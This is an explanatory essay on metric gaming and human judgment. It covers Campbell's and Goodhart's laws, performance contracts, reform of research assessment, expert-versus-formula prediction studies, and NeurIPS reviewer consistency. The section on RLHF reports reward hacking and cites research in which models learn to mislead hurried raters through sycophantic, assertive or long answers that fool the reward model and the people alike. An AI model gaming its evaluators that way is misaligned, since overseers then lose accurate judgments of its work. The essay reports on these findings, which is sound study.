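# Human judgment as a safeguard against metric gaming, and how judgment is gamed in turn

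## What are metric gaming, holistic judgment and a proxy?

Metric gaming means raising a measured score without improving what the score should measure. Critics of performance targets have found it in schools, police departments, factories and armies, and researchers who train language models now find it too. A common remedy is to ask someone who knows the work to judge it, either alongside the score or in place of it. How well this works depends on what happens to the judgment once rewards are tied to it too.

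In an early case, the schools of Texarkana, Arkansas, hired a private firm in the 1969–70 school year to teach children who were behind, using teaching machines and individualized lessons, and agreed to pay it by results. Hall and Stucker (1971), in *Performance Contracting in Education*, define this kind of performance contract as one in which pupils' measured achievement determines the contractor's payment. According to the General Accounting Office's 1973 report to Congress, *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity’s Performance Contracting Experiment*, the Texarkana firm would be paid for raising achievement beyond a guaranteed minimum of one grade level, and the first reports indicated success. The social psychologist Donald Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, attributes the reported success to the contractors teaching pupils the answers to specific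 items on the final test, which it took an outside evaluator to discover.

The contractors argued that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test, and that they had delivered them. Most people found this scandalous, but Campbell adds that educators were still debating a milder practice, coaching pupils on similar items from other tests, so the boundary of the concept was unclear from the start. Meanwhile, the good early reports had prompted the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), a federal anti-poverty agency, to set up its own trial of performance contracts in 18 school districts, at a cost of about $6 million.

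Campbell drew on this and similar cases to propose what is now called Campbell's law. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." Both harms occurred in Texarkana, where the scores stopped showing what the children knew and they were taught test answers in lessons that could have taught them reading. Campbell proposed the law for "at least" the United States and called his evidence predominantly anecdotal, though he thought Soviet experience with production targets also supported it.

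Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote the original wording, which says that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." *What Is Goodhart’s Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions that were operating when someone collected the data. Test scores track general competence when teachers are teaching for general competence, as they do in ordinary classrooms, but the Texarkana contract produced a different kind of classroom. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in an open-science glossary, credits the later and best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to Strathern in 1997.

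A metric is a number that people use to track how well something is going. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) gives metrics two uses, measuring systems and motivating behavior, and the the trouble comes from the second. Campbell's comparison of two Chicago statistics illustrates this. The city's vote counts were protected by elaborate precautions and its census by hardly any, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote counts. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while almost nothing political had depended on the census until shortly before he wrote.

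"Proxy" is the wider term, covering anything observable that stands in for the real goal when someone hands out rewards. Measures such as total weight or number of items described a Soviet factory's output reasonably well until planners made them official goals. A nail factory with a weight target then made the largest nails, and one with a target for the number of items made the smallest. Both figures were proxies for useful nails, but a proxy does not have to be a figure. If a supervisor's good opinion decides who gets the bonus, that opinion is a proxy for good work.

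People game a proxy when they have a stake in it. Rothstein (2008), in *Holding Accountability to Account*, lists gaming alongside goal distortion and corruption as the things that compromise incentive plans in education. He contrasts it with the behavior of workers at the Hawthorne factory in the 1920s, who worked harder whenever social scientists studied them, whether the lights were turned up or down, even though they had nothing riding on the findings. Rewards and punishments give people a reason to appear more competent than they are, if necessary by deception. But people can game a proxy without deception. When employment offices rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help, without having to falsify records. Trained models can also game a proxy, so that their reward rises while the intended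 quality does not. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term that does not imply intent.

Holistic judgment is an overall verdict on quality, made by looking at the whole work rather than adding up scores on preset criteria. An experienced teacher would have been using it if they had sat in on the Texarkana lessons for a week and concluded that the children were learning answers by rote.

### Four things a judge can do

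A judge can play quite different roles in a system of rewards, and people can easily use evidence about one role to defend another.

Human judgment can replace a metric altogether, as when a supervisor evaluates an employee's work for the year without using a score. Rothstein reports that private-sector incentive schemes rely primarily on subjective evaluation because numerical schemes had perverse consequences.

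Or the judge can keep the number and interpret what it means. Campbell's example of police clearance rates (the share of crimes that a force solves) shows why a number might need interpreting. Under pressure to raise the rate, some officers failed to record complaints or delayed recording them until they had solved the case. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Someone who knows how a station handles complaints and confessions can recognize when a rising rate reflects a change in paperwork, which the rate alone doesn't show.

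Overruling goes further, because the judge's conclusion stands even though it contradicts the number. Texarkana ended roughly this way, since the evaluator's discovery discredited scores that had looked excellent. Campbell favoured a mild form, in which figures that contradict the views of people on the spot stay suspect until someone explains the discrepancy.

The power to overrule can also help the party under evaluation. In OEO's own trial, the teaching firms had earned an average of only 33 percent of the possible payment, based on their pupils' test gains. OEO officials then credited the firms with about $845,000 for lost teaching time, and in one district and part of another they dropped the incentive terms and reimbursed costs instead. They had reason to adjust the payments, because conditions had varied greatly between schools and had in places hurt the firms' work. GAO still thought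 that many of the adjustments went beyond the contracts. The contracts were meant to tie pay to results, but GAO found that after the adjustments, final payments to the three firms that had settled bore little, if any, relationship to pupils' achievement.

The remaining job of human judgment is to supply the verdicts that make up a new number, as in opinion surveys and elections. Each respondent only adds an answer to the total, and doesn't interpret or overrule anything. Campbell expected these totals to come under the same pressure as other metrics. He predicted that once surveys decided the fate of local services, political organizations would campaign for the answers they wanted, and some would try the equivalent of stuffing the ballot box. Human judgment also does this job in the training of language models.

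### How verdicts become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that get high ratings from people, or from a model that predicts their ratings. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for turning a prompt into an output.

1. People compare outputs. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the developer collects a large number of these choices.
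2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the choices. It gives each answer a single score, and training adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred tend to score higher. After that it can score answers that no person has ever read.
3. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy toward whatever scored well. This cycle repeats many times.

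The reward model is used because having a person judge the outputs in every training cycle would be far too expensive. In the simplest version, the raters therefore finish before the policy starts to change, and nobody asks them later whether they approve of what it writes.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The oracle reward is what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer or a program that works. The human reward is the judgment that developers can get in practice, typically from one person with limited time. The proxy human reward is an automatic imitation of that judgment, usually a reward model, and it is the only one of the three that the policy trains on.

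Wen and colleagues note that the oracle reward also typically comes from people. These are experts, often several of them, working without a time limit. Much of the difference between the true goal and the everyday verdict therefore comes from how many people judge, how much they know and how long they have.

Hurried raters take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors. According to earlier studies cited by Wen and colleagues, they also tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy). A standard measure of these mistakes is the false positive rate, the share of wrong or bad outputs that a judge accepts as right or good.

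A reward model, which is trained to imitate human judgment, can also diverge from it. The model learns from a limited set of human choices and can reward a feature that merely correlated with approval. In one case that Wen and colleagues cite, a reward model was trained on upvotes from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and the policy trained against it began writing long, lower-quality answers.

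Wen and colleagues report correlations that give some idea of the size of both gaps on a programming task. They imitated human evaluators crudely, by checking whether a program passed the two simplest available tests. The result of this check correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, so on this task, at least, the verdicts were more closely linked to the imitation than to the truth.

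How much a human judge helps depends heavily on which gap a policy exploits. People can catch an exploit that works only on the automatic score. For example, an earlier summarization model trained against ROUGE, a simple automatic score, wrote barely readable summaries that anyone who looked at them could reject. An exploit that also works on people is worse, because a second look from the same sort of person won't catch it. Wen and colleagues argue that such an exploit should also be harder to learn, since the policy never observes the human verdict directly. But the reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses, so a trick that works on the reward model may well work on the raters too. In their experiments, human approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed.

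Verdicts can also come from sources other than raters comparing pairs of answers. A developer can write the judgment down in advance as a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring an output. An AI judge is a language model that grades outputs, with or without a rubric. Annotator feedback comes from people the developer pays to rate outputs, while user feedback comes from people who react to the product as they use it, for instance with a thumbs-up. The two groups want different things, since annotators have instructions to follow and users want their questions answered.

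Campbell framed his law for quantitative indicators, not for human judges, who can notice what nobody thought to count. That is roughly how the Texarkana scheme came to light. Yet Goodhart's reasoning doesn't seem to depend on numbers, so it may apply to judges too. Raters' approval of good answers is also an observed regularity, established before anything was optimizing for that approval, and Wen and colleagues treat its weakening under RLHF as a plain instance of Goodhart's law. Even the Chicago vote count, Campbell's first example of a statistic under pressure, was a tally of human choices, although cheating at the count differs from swaying the voters.

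## Why do critics of metrics want professional judgment beside the numbers?

Campbell's 1976 paper is best known for its warning about numbers, but it also explains what he thought human judgment could add to them. Campbell, a quantitative methodologist, was answering colleagues who had come to doubt that planned experiments were any use for evaluating social programs. He accepted many of their complaints, including that a fixed set of measurements records only the outcomes someone anticipated and that experiments are often too slow to be politically useful. But he didn't think the critics had found a better way to learn what a program had caused, so he gave judgment a limited role.

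### What Campbell thought judgment was for

Campbell thought that science goes on relying on common sense even while correcting it, whereas many social scientists supposed that in a true science, measurement replaces common sense. Campbell's example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, a drawing in which the arrowheads on two lines make the shorter line look longer. Someone who checks with a ruler rejects that one perception by trusting many other perceptions and assumptions, such as that they are reading the ruler correctly and that it didn't stretch in a warm hand between one line and the next.

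Campbell points out that laboratory meters often malfunction, and that here too people usually find the fault through qualitative knowledge, plus assumptions about what the meter should show. If a thermometer reads 40°C in a room where everyone is shivering, people suspect the thermometer is faulty.

He therefore wanted evaluators to systematically collect the opinions that a program's staff, its clients, their families and local observers had already formed about it. Most quantitative evaluations used only a few anecdotes. When these opinions contradict the quantitative results, evaluators should treat the results as suspect until they understand why they differ.

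This rule calls for an investigation and doesn't presume that the judges are right. Campbell says that neither source is infallible, and he stressed doubts about numbers because he thought his fellow methodologists needed reminding that numbers could be just as mistaken as opinions. An investigation can also confirm a number. Campbell praises a study by Berl Kutchinsky of reported sex crimes in Denmark, which fell around the time the country lifted its restrictions on pornography. Kutchinsky knew that such figures depend on whether citizens complain and how police respond, so reports could have dropped without any drop in offenses. He studied the attitudes of both groups over time and concluded that, for child molestation at least, the fall was real. Campbell doesn't present this as an example of his rule, but it shows how the rule should work, since Kutchinsky doubted the figures because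 he knew how they were produced, and then did more research to check them.

Campbell also had reservations about judgment, and rejected what he called "qualitative clairvoyance", the hope that a perceptive observer can see directly what a program has done, without the slow and indirect inferences of science. He applied this criticism to a federal scheme in which school systems that won extra money for innovations were to have anthropologists observe the results. In one city of 100,000 people, five anthropologists were to spend five years observing. They had never studied another American school system. They arrived after the program had started, so they couldn't know what the schools had been like before, and nobody had scheduled them to visit a comparable system that was not changing. Campbell reserved final judgment until he saw their work, but he doubted that anyone in their position could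 tell which of the things they saw were due to the program.

Campbell objected to the position of these observers. Parents whose older children had gone through the same schools, and teachers who had stayed throughout, could compare before and after. Teachers who had transferred from similar systems could compare across places. Campbell would have asked all of them, probably by questionnaire, and he would have liked to ask the same questions before the program began and in a system without the reform. This would turn the qualitative judgments back into numbers, in something close to an experiment. He wanted observers alongside test scores and control groups, and he complained that American evaluations tended to swing from one method entirely to the other.

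Campbell expected questionnaires to be corrupted too, through campaigns and a kind of ballot-box stuffing, once the answers affected local services. This was partly because he thought respondents in the United States would soon have a legal right to know beforehand what a survey was for, to receive the results and to use them politically. People who know that a bad report will bring more money have a reason to exaggerate their complaints, and people who have seen the last set of results may go along with the majority. Campbell still thought surveys would be useful if researchers could develop safeguards. But most of the opinions he trusted to expose a faulty number did not yet affect how money was distributed.

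### Muller and metric fixation

Four decades later, the historian Jerry Muller (2018) argued for judgment in an article adapted from his book *The Tyranny of Metrics*. He had come to the subject as chair of a history department. According to *Foes of Judgment*, Gary Saul Morson's review of the book in The American Scholar, Muller had to gather more and more figures of no real use because other chairs were gaming the system and each department had to keep up.

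Muller calls the problem "metric fixation" and describes it as a combination of two beliefs. The first is that organizations can and should replace judgment acquired through talent and experience with standardized numerical indicators of comparative performance. The second is that the best way to motivate people is to attach financial or reputational rewards and penalties to those indicators. Someone can hold either belief without the other, because the first is about what can be learned from numbers and the second is about how people behave once the numbers affect them. A hospital, for example, might rely entirely on statistics to find out what it does badly while paying every surgeon the same salary.

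Most of Muller's examples of gaming concern the second belief. He does not object to police departments using crime reports to decide where to send patrol cars. But if promotions depend on the rate of major crimes in a district, some officers stop recording crimes or downgrade them to misdemeanors. Surgeons can learn from comparing their results, but if the results are public, some protect their reputations by turning away patients with complicated problems. Morson's review also describes hospitals that faced penalties when patients returned soon after a procedure. These hospitals reclassified the returning patients as outpatients or sent them to the emergency room.

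In each case the measure can stay the same while its users and purpose change. Muller contrasts practitioners who use data to improve their own work with outsiders who use it to reward and punish. This makes his position more moderate than his book's title suggests. The American Scholar's review notes that he accepts performance metrics for identifying especially bad performers, and that appropriate measurement has validated new medical procedures for preventing mistakes and infections.

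The book includes a checklist of when and how to use metrics as a complement to judgment based on experience. In the article, Muller names the decisions that no measurement can make for an organization:

- whether to measure at all
- what to measure
- how to evaluate the significance of the results
- whether to attach rewards or penalties to them
- who gets to see them

Surgeons' operating results can help colleagues learn if they circulate inside the department, but if the hospital publishes them, surgeons may turn away difficult patients. Muller therefore wants the people exercising judgment to decide whether a number should exist, and what should depend on it, before they interpret or overrule it.

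He also thinks the judges must understand the purposes and peculiarities of their own department or clinic, because otherwise they can't know which cases are harder or more important than a standard measure can capture. He distrusts executives who move between industries on the theory that every organization responds to the same tools. Campbell's anthropologists would also have lacked this local knowledge, at least when they arrived.

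### How the argument became policy in research assessment

Universities and research funders have gone further than most other institutions in writing the case for judgment into official policy. Their decision-makers constantly have to compare researchers whose work they may have no time to read, and they can use two numbers as a shortcut. The journal impact factor is the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive. The h-index is the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

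Signatories of DORA's *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* agree not to use journal metrics, such as the impact factor, as a substitute for judging the quality of individual articles, or in decisions on hiring, promotion and funding. This general recommendation is fairly narrow, because it doesn't restrict other kinds of metrics. The declaration also asks funders to tell applicants clearly that a paper's scientific content matters much more than publication metrics or the name of the journal.

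*The Leiden Manifesto for research metrics* (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015), written mostly by specialists in measuring science, lists ten principles. The first is that quantitative evaluation should support expert assessment and never replace it. The manifesto's evidence on the h-index shows why evaluators need to know the field. The highest values are about 200 in the life sciences, 100 in physics and only 20 to 30 in the social sciences, so an h-index of 25 could belong to a leading sociologist or an unremarkable biologist. Some computer scientists have an h-index of around 10 in one database and 20 to 30 in another. The index also tends to rise with age even if a researcher publishes nothing new, because old papers keep collecting citations.

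The same principle also supports using metrics to check judgment, which summaries tend to leave out. Hicks and Wouters say that metrics can challenge biases in peer review, and that judging colleagues is difficult without a range of relevant information. Using each to check the other is close to Campbell's view that neither is infallible.

Britain considered whether metrics could replace peer review in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), its national assessment of university research. *The Metric Tide* (Wilsdon, Allen and colleagues, 2015), an independent review of the question, concluded that metrics should support expert judgment, not replace it. Social Science Space (2015) lists gaming among the reasons, along with an earlier British trial of citation data. The evaluation of that trial, in 2008 and 2009, found that citations were not robust enough to use in a formula or as a primary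 indicator of quality, though they might improve expert review.

The review has weaker evidence for its support of peer review. WiredGov's press release *Metrics cannot replace peer review in the next REF* says that peer review has widespread support despite its flaws, and that a significant minority would like more use of metrics if people handled them carefully. This is evidence of what researchers, who do the reviewing themselves, will accept, but it doesn't show that peer review is accurate or hard to influence.

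The most ambitious of these documents is the *Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment* (2022), which the European University Association (EUA) publishes with other bodies. It is the basis of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). Signatories commit to base assessment primarily on qualitative evaluation, centred on peer review and supported by quantitative indicators. They also commit to abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index, and to avoid using university rankings when assessing researchers.

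The text calls peer review the most robust method known for assessing quality, but cites no study to support this. It also counts the research community's control of peer review as an advantage, though that concerns who holds power more than who judges well. The text does ask for evidence on newer qualitative methods, such as CVs in which researchers describe their contributions in prose, and its suggested steps for reform include asking how a new approach might be gamed.

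The agreement is not legally binding. Signatories promise to share their first steps and an action plan within about a year of signing, and to complete at least one cycle of reviewing and developing their assessment by the end of 2027 or within five years. The coalition follows their progress mainly through their published self-assessments. Campbell would probably have worried about this, since he had watched American agencies write progress reports mainly to justify the next year's budget. The stakes are lower for coalition members, though, because the agreement provides no funding that could be withheld.

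By early 2026 the agreement had 921 signatories, including 800 formal members of the coalition, according to SwissCore's *ARRA 3 years on* (2026). SwissCore summarizes an independent study for the European Commission that analysed 263 action plans and interviewed 15 signatories. Most plans specifically addressed recognizing a wider range of contributions, but only about one in six discussed avoiding rankings in detail. The plans generally covered the core commitments less well than supporting ones such as resources and communication. Many institutions were waiting for national laws, funders' rules or ministry decisions that they couldn't change themselves.

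Assessment practice has changed less than the number of signatures suggests. A survey by one of the coalition's working groups, which SwissCore also reports, found that publication counts, grant income and citation metrics still carry the most weight in assessments of excellence and careers. Meanwhile, political support is growing. Anand (2026), in *Shared Principles, Shared Progress*, reports that CoARA and DORA issued a joint statement after a conference in Copenhagen in December 2025. *Research assessment reform as a key part of the ERA Act*, a submission to a consultation on European research law, proposes writing the principle of qualitative assessment into the act itself.

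Judging also takes time, which is in short supply. According to EUA's agreement, more qualitative assessment could require extra resources unless institutions assess people less often. SwissCore reports record numbers of applications to research funders across Europe, with increases of more than 30 percent in a single year in some areas of the EU's main research program. Reviewers with more proposals to read may well turn to publication counts.

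### Three arguments about what judges know

Critics of metrics tend to conflate several arguments for judgment that need different evidence. Three of them concern information that a judge has and the number leaves out. These arguments could be true even if nobody tried to game the metric.

Professionals can judge things that nobody measured. Muller's example is mentoring and cooperating with colleagues, which an organization can evaluate but has no standard way to measure. Campbell's opponents had made a related complaint, that experiments record only the outcomes someone thought of in advance. There is good evidence that metrics leave out important things. Teachers whose pupils face a high-stakes test spend less time on whatever the test omits, and Muller describes doctors who look for the diseases they have an incentive to find and overlook symptoms of others.

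The critics offer much less evidence that a judge would have noticed what the metrics missed. One case in the Leiden Manifesto even suggests the opposite. Hicks and Wouters describe a group of European historians in a psychology department who received a fairly low rating in a national peer-review exercise. They wrote books, while the assessment looked for articles in journals that a particular database indexed. The reviewers were in a position to see that historians write books, but the rating was still low. The coalition's survey suggests something similar about mentoring, which assessments still undervalue although a committee could easily ask about it.

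A better metric can also sometimes include what the old one missed. Hicks and Wouters suggest indicators based on high-quality research published in languages other than English, so that sociologists who write about Spanish labour law in Spanish get credit. The argument for judgment is strongest where nobody can say in advance what to count, as with mentoring.

**Professionals can use judgment in cases that the rule-makers did not foresee.** Muller describes judgment as knowing which cases are harder or more important than the standard measure allows for. Morson traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that truths in medicine, navigation and ethics hold only for the most part, so practitioners cannot work by formula alone. A surgeon with a high patient death rate may be careless, or may accept patients whom other surgeons refuse. A head of surgery who knows the patients can tell which it is.

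Better information would improve the incentives here as well, because a surgeon gains nothing by turning away a difficult patient if the people who decide on promotions allow for difficult cases. But Muller's article shows only how surgeons react to published scores. A direct test of the claim would compare those surgeons with surgeons in hospitals where informed colleagues decide on promotions.

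Discretion to make exceptions also has a drawback. In the federal trial of performance contracts, officials' allowances for the teaching firms nearly eliminated the link between pay and results. Campbell wrote scathingly that program administrators balked at choosing participants by lottery, because it felt like playing God, yet were quite comfortable using their own "incompetent and partisan judgement". They also liked being free to make exceptions to their own rules. Someone with the discretion to accept good excuses can also accept bad ones, and an outsider will find it hard to tell which kind was accepted.

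**Judges can notice that a measure has failed.** This argument, drawn from the laboratory meter, has the best evidence of the three. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that students were being taught test answers. Campbell reports that the Seattle teachers' union acted as the watchdog in a later American trial of performance contracts. He wanted researchers to study how people had uncovered corruption in cases like these, and to build the features that had helped them into new programs.

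Neither watchdog stood to earn money from the scores. The union may have had its own reasons to look for faults in a scheme that paid private contractors to teach, but those reasons would have discouraged it from inflating the results. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to human judgment and how much to the watchdogs' having no stake in a high score. Campbell's paper doesn't separate the two, and he saw that they can conflict. He thought agencies were right to fear that programs would judge themselves too favorably, but that the separate evaluators they hired tended to lack essential knowledge of what had happened. The staff who collected the data often understood it best, but their colleagues would have seen a dissenting report as disloyal, so he proposed that sponsors officially invite every member of an evaluation team to write one.

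An Australian case shows that a second metric, and not only professional judgment, can expose problems with the first. In the 1990s the government funded university research by a formula based largely on how many papers each institution published, and in 2000 a paper in a refereed journal was worth about 800 Australian dollars. Hicks and Wouters report that the number of papers went up, but citation data revealed that they appeared in journals that received fewer citations, which suggests that quality fell. Universities had little reason to inflate their citations, because the formula didn't directly reward them.

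Hicks and Wouters conclude from cases like this that evaluators should always use several indicators, since a single one invites gaming. Campbell had also assumed that using several would help, but he noted that V. Ridgeway, who wrote in 1956 about the harmful effects of performance measures, doubted it. If money depends on every indicator, people have reason to game them all.

### The argument that judges are harder to aim at

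The remaining argument for judgment is about incentives. With a formula, everyone knows what to aim at. An Australian university, for example, could work out what one more paper was worth before anybody wrote it. A panel that reads the work doesn't set such values in advance. If people cannot predict what will impress the panel, their safest plan may be to do good work.

The argument is plausible, but the critics mostly leave it implicit and none of them tests it. They do show that people game numbers once rewards depend on them. Muller's comparisons keep the metric the same and change the stakes, as when surgical results go from private to public. Testing whether judges are harder to game would require keeping the stakes the same and replacing the metric with a judge. Signatures on a declaration cannot provide that evidence, and neither can the Commission's study of the European reforms,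 which aimed to describe the progress of implementation, not rate it as a success or failure.

The reformers' principles also make judges easier to predict. Hicks and Wouters want evaluators to collect and analyse data openly, by rules set beforehand, and to let researchers check the results. Signatories of EUA's agreement promise to show the people they assess the criteria and, as far as confidentiality allows, the reviews or the outcome of deliberations. This openness has good reasons behind it, since a secret standard protects prejudiced panels as well as careful ones. Muller acknowledges that members of groups who may have suffered from social bias tend to identify judgment with prejudice, which makes "objective" numbers attractive to them. But applicants also learn what a panel likes from each criterion it publishes and each decision it explains, so an institution will usually have to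 compromise between having judges who explain themselves fully and having judges who are hard to predict.

Campbell expected organized campaigns to influence survey respondents, and he didn't count on unpredictability to protect judgment. Nobody can know beforehand what each respondent will answer, but a campaign only needs to move enough of them in the direction it wants. He also advised evaluators to assess policies and never individual administrators or clients, partly out of what he called cowardice, because people whose careers are at stake have the power to sabotage an evaluation and will try to use it. That advice applies to evaluations based on judgment as well as those based on tests.

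Unpredictability also protects a judge less when the person being judged gets more tries. A researcher who comes up for promotion a few times in a career learns little about a committee's tastes, but one who could submit thousands of versions of an application and see a score for each would learn a great deal, even if the committee had never written down its criteria. RLHF gives a language model roughly this opportunity, because the reward model scores its answers over and over during training.

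## How accurate is expert judgment when nobody is trying to influence it?

Using human judgment to check a metric only helps if the judgment is fairly accurate to begin with. Psychologists have studied this since at least the 1950s, mostly by giving an expert and a simple formula the same information about people and comparing their predictions. Some of those people no doubt wanted to make a good impression, but because the expert and the formula had the same information, the comparison shows how well the expert used it.

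### Experts and formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed early comparisons of two ways of making predictions in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In the clinical method, an expert thinks informally about the facts of a case, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical or mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure combines the facts. Grove and Meehl later counted 136 studies comparing the two and found that the mechanical method was almost always as good or better (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

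The formulas' advantage is modest, though. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues' meta-analysis of studies of health and behavior, found that mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate than experts' predictions on average. The formula did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Experts were often about as accurate as the formula, but rarely more accurate.

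The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives a typical example from his department at the University of Oregon. In 1969, professors there rated 111 graduate students admitted a few years earlier. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated with the professors' ratings at only 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A formula using a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. When Dawes gave the three items equal weight, the correlation rose to 0.48.

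The figure for the committee comes from only 23 of the students, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. The sample also excludes everyone the committee turned down, and the committee may have been right about many of them. The standard of success was also a human judgment, made by professors who by then knew the students. So the example shows that reading an application is a poor way to predict what professors will later think of a student, not that the professors were wrong. Muller, who wants judges with local knowledge, could easily accept that.

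Dawes's explanation for why equal weights did so well, even though nobody had tuned them to the data, is that people are bad at combining different kinds of information. Suppose one applicant has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Most judges would agree that better grades can make up for a lower score, but few know how much better the grades need to be. A formula applies the same trade-off to every file, while a judge may well make it differently from one file to the next.

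The best evidence for this explanation comes from formulas fitted to the judges' own predictions. Researchers recorded a judge's predictions, worked out which weights best reproduced them, and used the resulting formula in place of the judge. In a study at the University of Illinois, psychology students predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, and each judge's formula was more accurate than the judge. Formulas fitted in the same way also outperformed 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at diagnosing neurosis or psychosis from a personality test. Since each formula is based entirely on the judge's own predictions, its advantage probably comes from leaving out the judge's inconsistencies.

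Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which experts did better than formulas fitted to their judgments. Forty-three loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt and were right 74 percent of the time, against 72 percent for the formulas. The result is disputed, because when another researcher rescaled the financial data, 72 percent of the formulas did better than their loan officers. The precise weights in a formula seem to matter little. Dawes (1972) had already argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that formulas with random weights could outperform real judges.

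Dawes still thought experts were indispensable, because somebody has to decide what to look for, describe it in a usable form, and know whether more of it is a good or a bad sign. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula using the features the same doctors had coded did. Kuncel (2013) likewise finds in later reviews that people are effective at collecting information but less effective at combining it into a decision.

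Dawes's findings weaken the case for holistic judgment, because experts do worst at overall verdicts. They do much less to weaken Campbell's claim that people on the spot can notice when a measure has gone wrong, since experts are good at noticing. Dawes also limits his conclusion to cases where the expert and the formula have the same information, so it may not apply to a head of surgery who knows more about the patients than the formula includes. But his findings suggest that she should rate each patient's risk and let a formula adjust the death rate, rather than adjust it in her head.

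### Two committees reading the same papers

Researchers can seldom check peer reviewers' verdicts against a later outcome, but they can run a weaker test by measuring whether different reviewers would make the same decision. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has done this twice by having two committees judge the same papers. Authors write their papers to please reviewers, but since both committees judged the same paper, most of the difference between their verdicts should come from the committees.

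*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) looks back at the first experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as program chairs in 2014. They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the committees that papers had been duplicated. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results with those of 2014.

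| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. They agreed on most papers because both rejected most papers, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 2021 figure also counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews as agreements. This is reasonable because most of those papers had probably received poor reviews, but leaving them out would raise the disagreement to about 27 percent.

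Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Disagreement in 2021 falls to 16 percent if decisions that a committee said could have gone the other way count as agreeing with the other committee's. The chairs later showed committee members the other committee's reviews. In 48 percent of the responses, the member called the paper borderline, in 45 percent they stood by their own decision, and in 7 percent they said the other committee had been right. In some more serious cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed.

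The two committees in 2021 agreed even less on which papers were the very best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would also be more arbitrary. They add that some authors put more effort into answering whichever committee seemed friendlier, which may have skewed the results somewhat.

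Cortes and Lawrence also tried to find out where the inconsistency came from. They treated each reviewer's score as the sum of three parts:

*score = f + b + e*

Here *f* is the part of a score that all reviewers of a paper share, *b* is how generous a reviewer is in general, and *e* is that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The estimated variances, based on about 6,000 scores, were 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *e*. So about half of the variation left after correcting for generosity came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

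Cortes and Lawrence then looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers over the following seven years. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, and a weak one, 0.22, among rejected papers. One rejected paper had collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. But citations are only a proxy for a paper's value, and the score was supposed to measure quality, not future influence. Reviewers also rated likely impact separately, and those ratings correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16 among accepted papers.

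### Single papers and whole universities

If reviewers disagree this much with each other, a metric's disagreement with them may not mean the metric is flawed. *The Metric Tide*, a British review, advised against replacing peer review with metrics. Its analysis covered 149,670 individual research outputs and found only weak correlations between metrics and reviewers' scores, according to *Metrics cannot replace peer review in the next REF*, an article on the higher-education website Wonkhe. Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, put those correlations at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 and argue that they address the wrong question.

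Britain's assessment exercise grades universities in each field, and the government uses the grades to distribute money. The exercise doesn't need to be right about every paper, because much of the luck that affects single papers should cancel out over a hundred papers from the same department. A good paper may attract few citations because it appeared at a bad moment, for example, or many because it annoyed people. A good deal of the luck in which reviewer read which paper should cancel out too.

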